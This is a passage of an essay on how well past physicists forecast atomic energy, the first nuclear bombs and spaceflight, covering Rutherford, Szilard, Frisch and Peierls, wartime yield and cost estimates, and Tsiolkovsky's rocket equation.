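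Rutherford discussed experiments of this kind in his address to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to the next day's report in *The Times*, reproduced in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011), he said that a reaction might yield much more energy than the proton supplied, but not on average, and that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The post calls this perfectly reasonable in context, and compares the proton method to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator. Europhysics News (2011) similarly accepts the remark as true of single reactions, and says that a chain reaction was needed to change the situation.

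This defence covers the words in *The Times*, but Rutherford went further. According to his biographer A. S. Eve, he said at Leicester that people could not control atomic energy to any commercially valuable extent and were "not likely ever" to do so. The failure of proton beams was weak evidence for such a sweeping forecast. It did not rule out other methods, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. In the same speech, Rutherford recalled that Kelvin had come to Leicester in 1907 and declared the atom indestructible.

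The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford meant what he said. In a passage that Backreaction quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might offer a way to harness nuclear energy, and that his public denials were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford understood how much energy the nucleus held and feared its release before people had learned to live in peace. But he could have feared such a weapon and still thought it unlikely. He had no method to hide in 1933, and the figures for proton beams gave him a genuine reason for doubt. If Jenkin is right, however, the remark isn't evidence of expert error, because Rutherford didn't believe it.

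### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. It impressed him, but he took it as fiction. By September 1933 he was a refugee in London and was considering leaving physics for biology. Szilard (1968) says in *Reminiscences* that he read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and was still pondering it when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that if an element split when a neutron hit it and gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of that element could sustain a chain reaction.

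Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction answered Rutherford's objection about averages. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, so most of the protons in a beam lose their energy without causing a nuclear reaction, and the experimenter has to supply energy for every one. Neutrons have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. If each successful hit also releases the neutrons for the next hits, the experimenter only has to start the process. The idea was conditional, though, because Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way.

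The element Szilard suspected was beryllium, a light metal. According to the published masses, a beryllium atom was heavy enough to break up into two helium atoms and a neutron with some energy left over. Szilard thought that a passing neutron might be enough to trigger the break-up. Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong. Beryllium is stable, and by modern figures the break-up absorbs energy equivalent to about one part in 5,000 of the atom's mass. Measurements of mass were accurate enough to show that atoms held millions of times more energy than explosives, but not yet accurate enough to show whether this particular reaction would release or absorb energy, which Szilard's choice of beryllium depended on.

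Szilard had trouble interesting anyone in his ideas. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England, though the Russian government might pay for them. Szilard then decided to have somebody test all 92 elements one after another, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000. When they met again after Hiroshima, Weizmann said he had tried to raise the money and failed.

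### The secret patent

Szilard began filing patent applications in March 1934. Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian physicist, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard took out a patent because he was so annoyed that Rutherford had rejected the idea. Szilard himself said he wanted to keep the idea from the public because he had read Wells and knew what a chain reaction could mean. Under British law, he could keep the patent secret only by assigning it to the government. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936.

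The historian Alex Wellerstein examines the document on his blog, Restricted Data, and finds it much more confused than the story of the traffic light suggests. In Szilard's main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one, which a beryllium nucleus then absorbs, emitting another double neutron. Szilard had no good evidence that double neutrons existed. Even if they did, each reaction would set off exactly one more, so the chain would continue without growing and could not cause an explosion. He also considered reactions that multiply, but his example was the beryllium reaction that absorbs energy.

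Szilard came closer to the truth in an early draft from March 1934. He described chains of ordinary neutrons, which he said required an element heavy enough to break up and release energy, and he named uranium and thorium as examples. He later removed the passage, and Wellerstein doubts that he was thinking of nuclei splitting in two. One reader of the blog replied that Szilard deserved more credit, given how unsettled nuclear physics was in 1934. Wellerstein answered that the patents look cleverer in retrospect because people ignore the parts that were wrong.

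The patent is important evidence because Szilard wrote it at the time, whereas he recorded his memoirs in about 1960, when he knew the outcome. Wellerstein mentions disputes over exactly when Szilard had his idea, but the March draft shows that he had the idea of a neutron chain in 1934. The rest of the patent shows that he also had several other ideas and no reliable way to choose among them.

### How much Szilard foresaw

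Katja Grace, a forecasting researcher, investigated whether Szilard had predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced its dangers. She did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarizes her findings, Szilard correctly foresaw that nuclear chain reactions could work and could power bombs thousands of times stronger than any then in use. He also expected that these weapons might matter greatly in the conflict with Germany.

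Szilard's most impressive forecast was of the bomb's power. In the letter offering his patent to the Admiralty, he wrote of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" (quoted by AI Impacts from Grace's report). A large bomb of the 1930s held perhaps a ton of explosive, and the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 13,000 tons. Szilard could get this right without knowing the fuel because the amount of energy stored in atoms had been public knowledge for thirty years, and a growing chain reaction would release it quickly. AI Impacts says it is uncertain how soon he expected such weapons, but thinks he may well have had fifteen years or more in mind, whereas the first bomb took eleven.

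Szilard's foresight had little practical effect before the discovery of fission. Grace could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that it did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace 2014), the historian favoured the second explanation and thought Szilard hoped officials would take the idea seriously enough to pay for research. Grace found that Szilard had more success in 1939, when he persuaded many physicists to withhold their results, which probably slowed the German project somewhat. He and Einstein also warned President Roosevelt that year, but the resulting committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

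Wellerstein also defends the physicists who ignored Szilard. He told Grace that they weren't unimaginative, because the scheme required a nuclear reaction that nobody knew to exist, and no experiment supported it. His description of Szilard as half crank and half visionary seems fair as a judgement of the patent, but £2,000 was a small sum for testing an idea whose consequences Szilard had described fairly accurately. Szilard's colleagues had good reason to think that beryllium would probably fail, but much less reason to think that all the other elements would.

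### Noddack, Landau and the missed discovery

By the end of 1934, different people had between them thought of most of the ideas needed to predict the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome was splitting uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons, but believed it was making new elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into several large pieces. Ord notes that she offered no proof and that her paper had little influence.

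In the same year the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction independently of Szilard. He didn't publish the idea, but he mentioned it to Rudolf Peierls, who later helped persuade the British government that a bomb was possible. Combining Noddack's suggestion with Szilard's or Landau's idea would have given the outline of a uranium bomb five years early, but nobody is known to have done this.

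Noddack had stated the idea in words that every nuclear physicist understood, so the obstacle was not a missing concept of the kind MacIntyre described. According to Wellerstein, physicists neglected her suggestion because they expected a bombarded nucleus to gain or lose a particle or two, and a complete rupture seemed far outside that range. Yet chemists could have tested it by looking for much lighter elements in the bombarded uranium, which is how Hahn and Strassmann found fission in 1938.

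Szilard's survey of the elements might also have led there, if he had found the money. Wellerstein is doubtful, because Szilard was starting far from uranium and was better at ideas than at experiments. But a survey of all 92 elements would eventually have reached uranium, and in March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn needed only one afternoon to detect the neutrons it gives off when it splits. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad he had not begun the search in Britain, because Germany might have used the results to build a bomb first.

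The discovery of fission made the chain reaction much easier to think of. Ord counts only two people, Szilard and Landau, who had the idea in the six years before news of fission came out in January 1939. Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently.

Szilard had nearly given up by then. His last candidate was indium. He and T. A. Chalmers had found that it decays at three different rates after neutrons strike it, although it has only two natural isotopes. Szilard hoped the third rate meant that the nucleus was splitting, but experiments at Rochester, New York, in 1938 showed that it came from an indium nucleus left in an excited state. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann's paper on uranium appeared on 6 January. Eugene Wigner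 told Szilard about the discovery that month, and on 26 January Szilard sent the Admiralty a telegram cancelling his letter.

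## Estimates of the bomb once fission was known

The discovery of fission in December 1938 gave physicists the kind of mechanism Szilard had been looking for since 1933. Within three years they were estimating how much uranium a bomb would need, how powerful it would be, what it would cost and when it could be ready. Nobody yet had enough of the material to test these estimates.

Some physicists saw the implications almost at once. Luis Alvarez read about fission in the *San Francisco Chronicle* and told Robert Oppenheimer, who gave theoretical arguments that it was impossible. A few hours later, Oppenheimer saw the large electrical pulses that splitting uranium atoms produced in a detector. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), within minutes he suggested that the splitting atoms should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

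Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission, was slower. He did not think of neutrons until his colleague Christian Møller suggested a chain reaction. Frisch first answered that fission must release too few neutrons to sustain one, because otherwise uranium deposits would not exist. He was using nature as evidence, much as people did when they argued from birds to aeroplanes. He was right that uranium ore does not explode, but this was no evidence about purified uranium-235, which does not occur in nature.

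### Fermi's ten percent

In early 1939 nobody had measured whether splitting uranium released neutrons. Szilard recalls in his memoir, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, that he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to persuade Enrico Fermi to keep the idea of a chain reaction secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", and Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that somebody could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him that chance of dying of pneumonia.

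Until Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", it could have meant one chance in ten or one in a million. Once Fermi said ten percent, it was clear that he and Szilard disagreed mainly about how to respond to that chance of something terrible. Szilard thought that they both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down an unproven possibility, and to Szilard, assuming the worst and taking precautions.

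Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March, about a month later. In April a French team reported an average of 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5, but either figure is more than enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Fermi's estimate of ten percent may still have been reasonable, since events with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. Szilard recorded the conversation some twenty years later and may have misremembered the number.

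### The energy in a kilogram

Physicists could calculate the energy of fission much more confidently. Lise Meitner and Frisch estimated the energy of the fragments as they flew apart and, separately, the mass lost when a uranium nucleus split. Both methods gave about 200 million electron volts (3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules) per fission. Experimenters at Columbia University soon confirmed the figure.

A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about

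6.02 × 10²³ × (1,000 / 235) ≈ 2.56 × 10²⁴ atoms.

If every atom splits, the kilogram releases

2.56 × 10²⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³ joules.

A thousand tons of TNT, or one kiloton, releases about 4.2 × 10¹² joules. A kilogram of uranium-235 can therefore release close to 20 kilotons, and no design can get more than that from fission.

This limit was enough to rule out some of the wilder forecasts of 1939. In May the *New York Times* science writer William Laurence wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. The munitions ship that blew up at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917 destroyed almost everything within three quarters of a mile. An explosion of 20 kilotons would be about eight times as powerful, but the blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so that distance would only about double.

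A real bomb releases much less than the limit, because the heat of the reaction drives the uranium apart before most of it has split. To forecast a bomb's power, physicists had to estimate what fraction would split in time. They also had to estimate the critical mass, and their worst scientific error was in that estimate.

### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In 1939 most physicists who thought a bomb possible expected it to be huge. Francis Perrin, in Paris, published an estimate that the critical mass was 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons. Szilard thought that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but that a boat could carry it. In April Niels Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough uranium-235 would take "the entire efforts of a country". In Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser, Henry Tizard, thought nobody could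 make a bomb, and the physicist Frederick Lindemann gave Winston Churchill similar advice.

Many of them had been thinking about slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 most readily. Ord explains that a bomb relying on slow neutrons would fizzle, because the uranium would heat up and blow apart too early. A reaction using fast neutrons might finish in time. In the autumn of 1939 Rudolf Peierls published a formula for the critical mass of a pure material in which fast neutrons cause fission, but he put no numbers into it. According to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch had joined Peierls in Birmingham by around February 1940, when he asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235. They put rough figures into the formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

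Frisch and Peierls explained the result to the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They wrote that earlier arguments had "seemed to exclude" a uranium bomb but had overlooked pure uranium-235. They gave the critical size as about one pound, and expected an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite that would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They also foresaw that wind would carry deadly radioactive material for miles and that the bomb could hardly be used without killing many civilians. They thought no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of using a similar one.

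The modern figure for the critical mass is about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times their estimate. Reed traces the error to their figure for the fission cross section, a measure of how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus it passes. Their figure was too high, so they underestimated how far neutrons would travel before causing another fission. The radius of a critical sphere depends on that distance, and its mass depends on the cube of the radius, so underestimating the radius by a factor of about four is enough to underestimate the mass by a factor of more than seventy.

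Frisch and Peierls wrote that "the only uncertainty concerns the critical size", because their estimate of it relied on unconfirmed theory, and they suggested how experimenters could settle the question. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed calls the estimate "far too low" but the analysis "fundamentally sound". This seems fair for the physics, but Frisch and Peierls were too confident about the engineering. They admitted that they had little experience of large chemical plants, and still wrote that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".

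### From the MAUD report to Hiroshima

Their memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, whose members said they had begun with "more skepticism than belief". By July 1941 the MAUD Committee (1941) had concluded that a bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. It warned that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass does not explode. The bomb's designers therefore had to commit to the factories on the basis of calculations, without first testing a model as an aircraft designer can.

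American scientists then made their own estimates. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported in November. A year later, a committee chaired by Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, prepared the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The last estimates in the table below are from April 1945, when the project's commander described the expected weapons in the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945).

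| Forecast | Material needed | Yield (TNT unless stated) | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Critical size about 1 lb (0.5 kg) | 1,000 tons of dynamite | "Not prohibitive" | At best, several months to separate the uranium |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | 25 lb (11 kg) | 1,800 tons in destructive effect | Plant: £5 million ($20 million) | Material by end of 1943 |
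| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | About 300 tons of energy per kg | Plant: $50–100 million; other costs about $30 million | Three or four years |
| Bush's committee, December 1942 | 15 to 25 kg | Up to 12,500 tons | Whole programme: about $400 million | "Good chance" by mid-1945 |
| Groves, April 1945 | No figure | Uranium: 8,000–20,000 tons; plutonium: 4,000–6,000 tons | No figure | Uranium bomb about 1 August; plutonium test in early July |
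| Outcome | About 51 kg of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb | Hiroshima: about 13,000 tons; Nagasaki: about 21,000 tons | Uranium plants: at least $870 million; whole programme: $1.83 billion | Plutonium test 16 July 1945; Hiroshima 6 August |

The designers of the Hiroshima bomb used more than the minimum amount of uranium, so the outcome in the second column is not a critical mass. Even so, the early estimates were mostly too low. Only the Academy's range was wide enough to include the amount used. Its members said they could not narrow it without better measurements of the cross section, which required separated uranium-235. They thought the exact size was not very important, because a larger bomb would also be more destructive. But Bush's committee pointed out a year later that a larger bomb needs larger and more expensive factories, and that the extra destruction has limited military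 value.

The estimates of energy per kilogram were much better. The Academy expected between 1% and 5% of the uranium to split. The Hiroshima bomb's 13 kilotons required about 0.66 kilograms to split, or 1.3% of its uranium-235. The bomb therefore released energy equal to about 255 tons of TNT per kilogram of uranium-235, close to the Academy's estimate of 300. Ord says the MAUD Committee expected the equivalent of 3,600 tons of TNT from 10 kilograms, or 360 tons per kilogram, which was within a factor of one and a half. The committee's estimate for the whole bomb was much too low mainly because it expected the bomb to contain less uranium.

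The Academy's members then made a good estimate less accurate by being cautious. They thought such a fast explosion would waste most of its energy as heat, so they cut the expected destructive effect to a tenth, or 30 tons of TNT per kilogram. They admitted that they had no experimental data on explosions of this kind. About half of a fission bomb's energy actually goes into the blast.

### Why the cost was so wrong

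The MAUD Committee expected its £5 million plant to produce about a kilogram of uranium-235 a day. The American plants cost more than forty times as much but didn't produce more. By Ord's figures, they were making enough for one Hiroshima bomb every two months by the end of the war, or about 0.85 kilograms a day. The committee therefore underestimated the cost of producing that much uranium-235, and the larger size of the American bombs doesn't explain the difference.

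The Americans also spent extra money to save time. They did not know which method of separating uranium would work, so they built plants for several. But the gaseous diffusion plant alone, the type the British had proposed, took about a quarter of the American budget, more than twenty times the British estimate. The British had worked only at laboratory scale, and the committee judged that the process did "not appear unduly difficult" as chemical engineering. The committee was taking the kind of inside view that misled Kahneman's textbook team, and no similar plant existed for comparison. Its estimate of operating costs was even less accurate. It expected to spend $1.4 million per bomb, and Ord puts the actual figure at about seventy times that.

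Later cost estimates were better but still too low. In December 1942 Bush's committee expected the whole programme to cost about $400 million, less than a quarter of the final total. It asked for $315 million more, but said that nobody could give the exact amount "even approximately" because too many factors were unknown.

### Why the dates were better

The forecasts of dates look surprisingly accurate. The Academy expected bombs within three or four years if the country made every possible effort, and the first one exploded three years and eight months later. The MAUD Committee's date was about a year and a half too early. But the committee had warned that any delay in starting would delay the bomb by the same amount, and the United States did not make a major commitment until September 1942, fourteen months after the committee reported. Adding those fourteen months gives a date of about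 the end of February 1945, less than five months before the first test.

Bush's committee was more careful. It saw an "extremely small" chance that monthly production could begin before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance before or during the first half of 1945. These estimates assumed that the project would have the highest priority for materials and workers, which made them ordinary conditional predictions in Popper's sense.

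The scientists deserve only part of the credit, however, because these dates were also targets. When something went wrong, the government spent more to stay on schedule. Problems that might have delayed a poorer project by years instead added hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost of this one. Ord is impressed that the uranium and plutonium bombs, which needed very different work, were ready within days of each other. He attributes this partly to accurate timetabling and partly to coincidence.

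### Guesses before the first test

The official history *Los Alamos* records that the most probable yield was still put at only 4,000 tons six days before the first explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The explosion released about 25,000 tons, according to Surf Wiki, which was more than the 20,000 for which the planners had made safety provisions.

Scientists at the laboratory ran a betting pool on the result:

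| Scientist | Guess (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer | 200 or 300 |
| George Kistiakowsky | About 1,000 |
| Hans Bethe | 8,000 |
| Isidor Rabi | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller | About 45,000 |

Accounts differ on some of these bets. *Los Alamos*, relying on hearsay, gives Oppenheimer's as 200 tons, while Science Musings (1992) gives 300. James Conant, a senior science administrator, wrote in *Notes on the "Trinity" Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* that his figure was 4,400 tons but that he never signed up.

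Most of the guesses were too low, and people often had more faith in their own part of the work than in other people's. Kistiakowsky, the chemist who led the conventional explosives team, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he was sure his part would work but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield. The physicists doubted his explosives, and Oppenheimer bet ten dollars against Kistiakowsky's salary that the device would not work at all.

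Groves had also expected less from the plutonium bomb than from the uranium bomb, because his scientists had not yet solved some of the plutonium bomb's technical problems. His range for the uranium bomb contained the actual yield, but his range for the plutonium bomb was about four times too low. The scientists by then knew far more nuclear physics than the MAUD Committee had known in 1941, but the yield now also depended on how well a complicated new device they had never tried would perform.

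### Five countries with the same physics

Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on nuclear weapons during the war. Ord calls this something of a natural experiment, since the scientists started with much the same published physics but their governments responded differently.

Not everyone noticed the importance of fast neutrons. By Ord's account, the American programme didn't consider a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb for two years, until the British explained it in 1941. He finds no sign that the Germans considered one, and says that, besides the British, only the Soviet programme definitely worked out the idea. But Badash and colleagues quote a letter of March 1939 in which Szilard, then in America, discusses "a fast neutron bomb" and expects it to be too heavy to fly. Szilard seems to have had the right kind of reaction in mind without working out how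 small a bomb of pure uranium-235 could be.

Frisch later said he had gone ahead because the idea was "reasonably obvious" and some German scientists had very probably had it too. He was apparently wrong about the German scientists. In their memorandum, he and Peierls had allowed that perhaps nobody in Germany had thought of it. An idea can look obvious to the person who has just had it, even when capable rivals with the same information have missed it.

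Other programmes made different mistakes in their reactor research. British and German scientists measured the properties of graphite wrongly and rejected it. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered it. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly, then assumed a poor arrangement of uranium inside the reactor and wrongly concluded that they would need enriched uranium. Ord points out that these were fairly easy steps, which teams got wrong once and didn't check again.

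Early interest did not decide the outcome either. When the war began, Germany alone had a military office devoted to the uses of fission, according to Badash and colleagues. The United States was slow. Its first committee kept the MAUD report from the scientists until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. Meanwhile, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and Conant had received a draft of the report through their London office, days after a disappointing American review. Bush then asked the physicist Arthur Compton to estimate the bomb's critical mass and destructive power, partly to check the British results, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Compton answered in the Academy report of November 1941.

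The American programme cost about $15 million in the three years before the government made a major commitment, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. At its peak it used about 0.4% of national income, a large sum but much less than "the entire efforts of a country". The MAUD forecast helped bring about the programme whose results it predicted, although its cost estimate was far too low and an accurate one might have been less persuasive.

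The German government could have afforded a large programme, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, but German physicists never made the case for one. The Soviet Union cut back its research after Germany invaded in 1941, and Ord counts only about 20 scientists on the project in 1943. It expanded the work quickly after Hiroshima, which proved to Soviet planners that a bomb was possible, roughly as birds had proved that flight was possible. Hiroshima also showed them that a bomb could be built in a few years.

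The countries' efforts were not independent, since the British taught the Americans and Soviet spies learned from both. The countries also differed in their wealth, their supply of scientists and how the war was going for them. With only one success before the war ended, nobody can reliably separate these causes. The comparison still suggests that people can make very different forecasts from the same published physics.

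Forecasts of rivals' progress were among the worst. In December 1942 Bush's committee thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead, but Germany had given its nuclear research a lower priority that year and never achieved a self-sustaining reaction. The committee warned that it had almost no real information and that such comparisons were "nearly pure speculation".

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

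Scientists also had to forecast whether a single test might destroy all life. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, and he wondered whether the heat could make light nuclei in the air or oceans fuse. That fusion might release enough energy to heat the surrounding material and keep the reaction spreading.

In 1922 Francis Aston had already mentioned the possibility of the hydrogen in all the water on Earth detonating at once, though he thought it too remote to take seriously. In 1942 Teller and his colleagues now had a specific process to analyse. Oppenheimer reported the danger to Compton, who later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". New calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had seemed possible only because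 Teller had deliberately made pessimistic assumptions.

They were right, but Ord questions whether they had good enough reason to be confident. Secrecy prevented outside scientists from checking the work, and the people doing it wanted the bomb to succeed. He compares their calculation with the one for the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. Los Alamos scientists expected a yield of 5 million tons of TNT and got three times as much, because they had assumed that one isotope in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. They had spent longer on their calculation than Teller's group did in 1942, and they knew more about fusion.

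Bravo doesn't show that the earlier calculation was unreliable in the same way, because a safety calculation can leave a wide margin for error, while a prediction of yield has to be roughly accurate. But both calculations depend on the scientists having considered every important reaction, and in 1954 they had not. Ord therefore doubts that Teller's group could have justified putting the chance of a serious error below 1%. He suggests that a second team could have studied the problem independently, and another could have argued against the test.

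The fact that the atmosphere did not catch fire is also poor evidence about the quality of the work, because nobody would have survived to observe the failure if the calculation had been wrong.

German leaders discussed a similar fear, in their case about fission. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that he asked Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be absolutely certain of keeping a nuclear reaction under control, and that Heisenberg gave no final answer. Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire, but he did not expect it to happen in his lifetime.

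### If the bomb had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if somebody in the 1930s or 1940s had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) quotes his conclusion: "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". Bostrom worries that a few people would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too. They could do far more damage if building a bomb took only a small workshop instead of the resources of a state.

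Nielsen calculates that the energy of one kiloton would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Bombs were expensive in the 1940s because uranium-235 is hard to separate and a bomb needs a fairly large amount of it. Nobody could have derived these facts from the heat of radium or the masses of atoms. Before 1938 a physicist could make a good estimate of the energy in a kilogram of uranium, but had no way to tell whether releasing it would require a government's resources or could be done in a garage.

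Even after the discovery of fission, it was not obvious how hard a bomb would be to build. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls believed that a pound of uranium-235 might be enough, that separating it might take several months, and that the plant need not be big enough to attract attention. They did not think an amateur could build a bomb, but the one they described was much easier to build than the real one, and nothing they knew ruled it out.

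The difficulty also depended partly on the method. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States used existing engineering techniques to develop gas centrifuges that, by Ord's figures, separate uranium about fifty times as efficiently as the wartime processes. Wartime teams had tried centrifuges and abandoned them, so even the people who built the first bombs did not know how efficiently uranium could be separated.

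Bostrom's word "lucky" is harder to defend, because it implies that easy bombs had some substantial chance of being possible, and nobody has a good way to calculate that chance. Nielsen argues that destruction on this scale could be easy even if it has never happened by accident. Natural processes combine materials more or less at random, and even billions of years cover only a tiny part of what is possible, but people who understand the physics can go straight to the combinations that matter. Frisch had mistakenly reasoned from nature in 1939, when he took the fact that uranium in the ground had not exploded as evidence that no chain reaction was possible.

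## Other inventions foreseen from physical law or from nature, and some that were not

Scientists foresaw atomic energy long before they could say what a bomb would cost or when one would be built. It was also easier to foresee spaceflight than to predict when it would happen, although its pioneers had more to base their predictions on.

### Spaceflight and the rocket equation

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a theory of spaceflight in 1903, the year of the first aeroplane. People had used rockets as fireworks and weapons for centuries, so he already had a means of propulsion and wanted to know how fast a rocket could go.

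Tsiolkovsky first ruled out the giant cannon that Jules Verne had used to send travellers to the Moon. In the 1903 paper, which appears in his *Selected Works* (2006), he calculated that even in a gun as tall as the Eiffel Tower, everything inside the shell would weigh 1,001 times as much as usual during firing. A rocket can reach the same speed gradually, over several minutes.

A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. Because momentum is conserved, each small amount of exhaust makes the rocket slightly faster, and the gain grows as the rocket gets lighter. Adding up all the gains gives the rocket equation

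v = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where v is the total speed gained, u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at the start, m₁ is its mass when the fuel has gone, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Tsiolkovsky got a value for u from the measured heat of burning hydrogen in oxygen. If all the heat became motion, the exhaust would travel at 5.7 km/s, and he said that nobody could yet assume more. Modern engines burning the same fuels reach about 4.4 km/s. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, but gravity and air resistance slow the climb, so a rocket needs to supply about 9.4 km/s in total. The required mass ratio is then

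m₀/m₁ = e^(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5.

Fuel must therefore make up about 88% of the rocket's mass, which leaves 12% for the tanks, the engines and anything the rocket carries. Doubling the speed squares the mass ratio, to about 72.

The equation also explains why rockets have stages. Suppose tanks and engines make up 12% of the weight of a fuelled stage. A single-stage rocket then falls just short of orbit even with no payload. If two stages each supply half the speed, each needs a mass ratio of only 2.9. The second stage doesn't have to carry the first one's empty tanks, so about 6.5% of the launch weight can be payload.

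The American rocket engineer Robert Goddard patented a multistage design in 1914, and NASA dates Tsiolkovsky's published theory of multistage rockets to 1929. Tsiolkovsky imagined a "train" of identical rockets, each carrying three times its own weight in fuel. For an exhaust speed of 4 km/s, his table gives a final speed of about 5.6 km/s for a single rocket, 8.5 km/s for the last rocket in a train of three, and 12 km/s for the last in a train of ten. He got some details wrong, as his trains start along a track hundreds of kilometres long and fire the front rocket first, whereas modern launchers usually fire the bottom stage first and have smaller stages towards the top.

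He was careful about dates. In 1903 he wrote that there was "a hundred times more to do than I have already done". In 1929 he expected the work to take many more decades and admitted that "when it will be accomplished is far from certain". Sputnik reached orbit in 1957 on a rocket that dropped its four boosters on the way up.

Tsiolkovsky could say much more about spaceflight in 1903 than Rutherford and Soddy could say about atomic energy in the same year. Their radium calculation gave an amount of energy but no way to release it. Tsiolkovsky had a law of motion, a measured fuel and a working mechanism, so he could calculate how well a rocket would perform as well as whether spaceflight was possible. Some educated people still misapplied the law. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial mocked Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum, in the mistaken belief that it would need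 something to push against.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Birds were evidence that flight was possible, but they gave no indication of when people would achieve it. Leonardo da Vinci, who sketched flapping machines in the 1480s, had the same evidence from birds as the Wright brothers did in 1903. The Wrights succeeded when they did partly because they had learned to control gliders, and partly because they could build a petrol engine that produced about 12 horsepower and weighed only about 180 pounds. In 1901, Wilbur Wright's own guess at the date was almost fifty years too late.

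Birds misled people most about propulsion. A bird's wings both hold it up and push it forward, so inventors kept trying to build machines that flapped. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a craft with a fixed wing for lift and a separate means of propulsion. Designers still used birds as a model after that. EBSCO's *Tsiolkovsky Proposes Using Liquid Oxygen for Space Travel* records that in 1894 Tsiolkovsky described a monoplane, which has a single pair of wings, in a work about "a birdlike flying machine".

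Birds also misled people about how large a flying machine could be. In 1888 the American geologist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds, and concluded that a practical flying machine was impossible. Physics does limit the size of birds. A bird twice as long in every direction would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area. It would have to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up, and would need about 11 times the power from eight times the muscle. At some size the muscles are no longer strong enough. But a petrol engine produces far more power for its weight than muscle does, so a flying machine can be much heavier than a bird. A loaded Boeing 747 weighs about 20,000 times as much as the heaviest flying birds.

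Yet birds also suggested how to control an aircraft, besides proving that flight was possible. The Wrights noticed that buzzards twist their wing tips to keep their balance, and they controlled their own aircraft by twisting its wings. A natural example can contain good engineering ideas, but inventors have to experiment to find out which ones to copy.

### The Sun and fusion power

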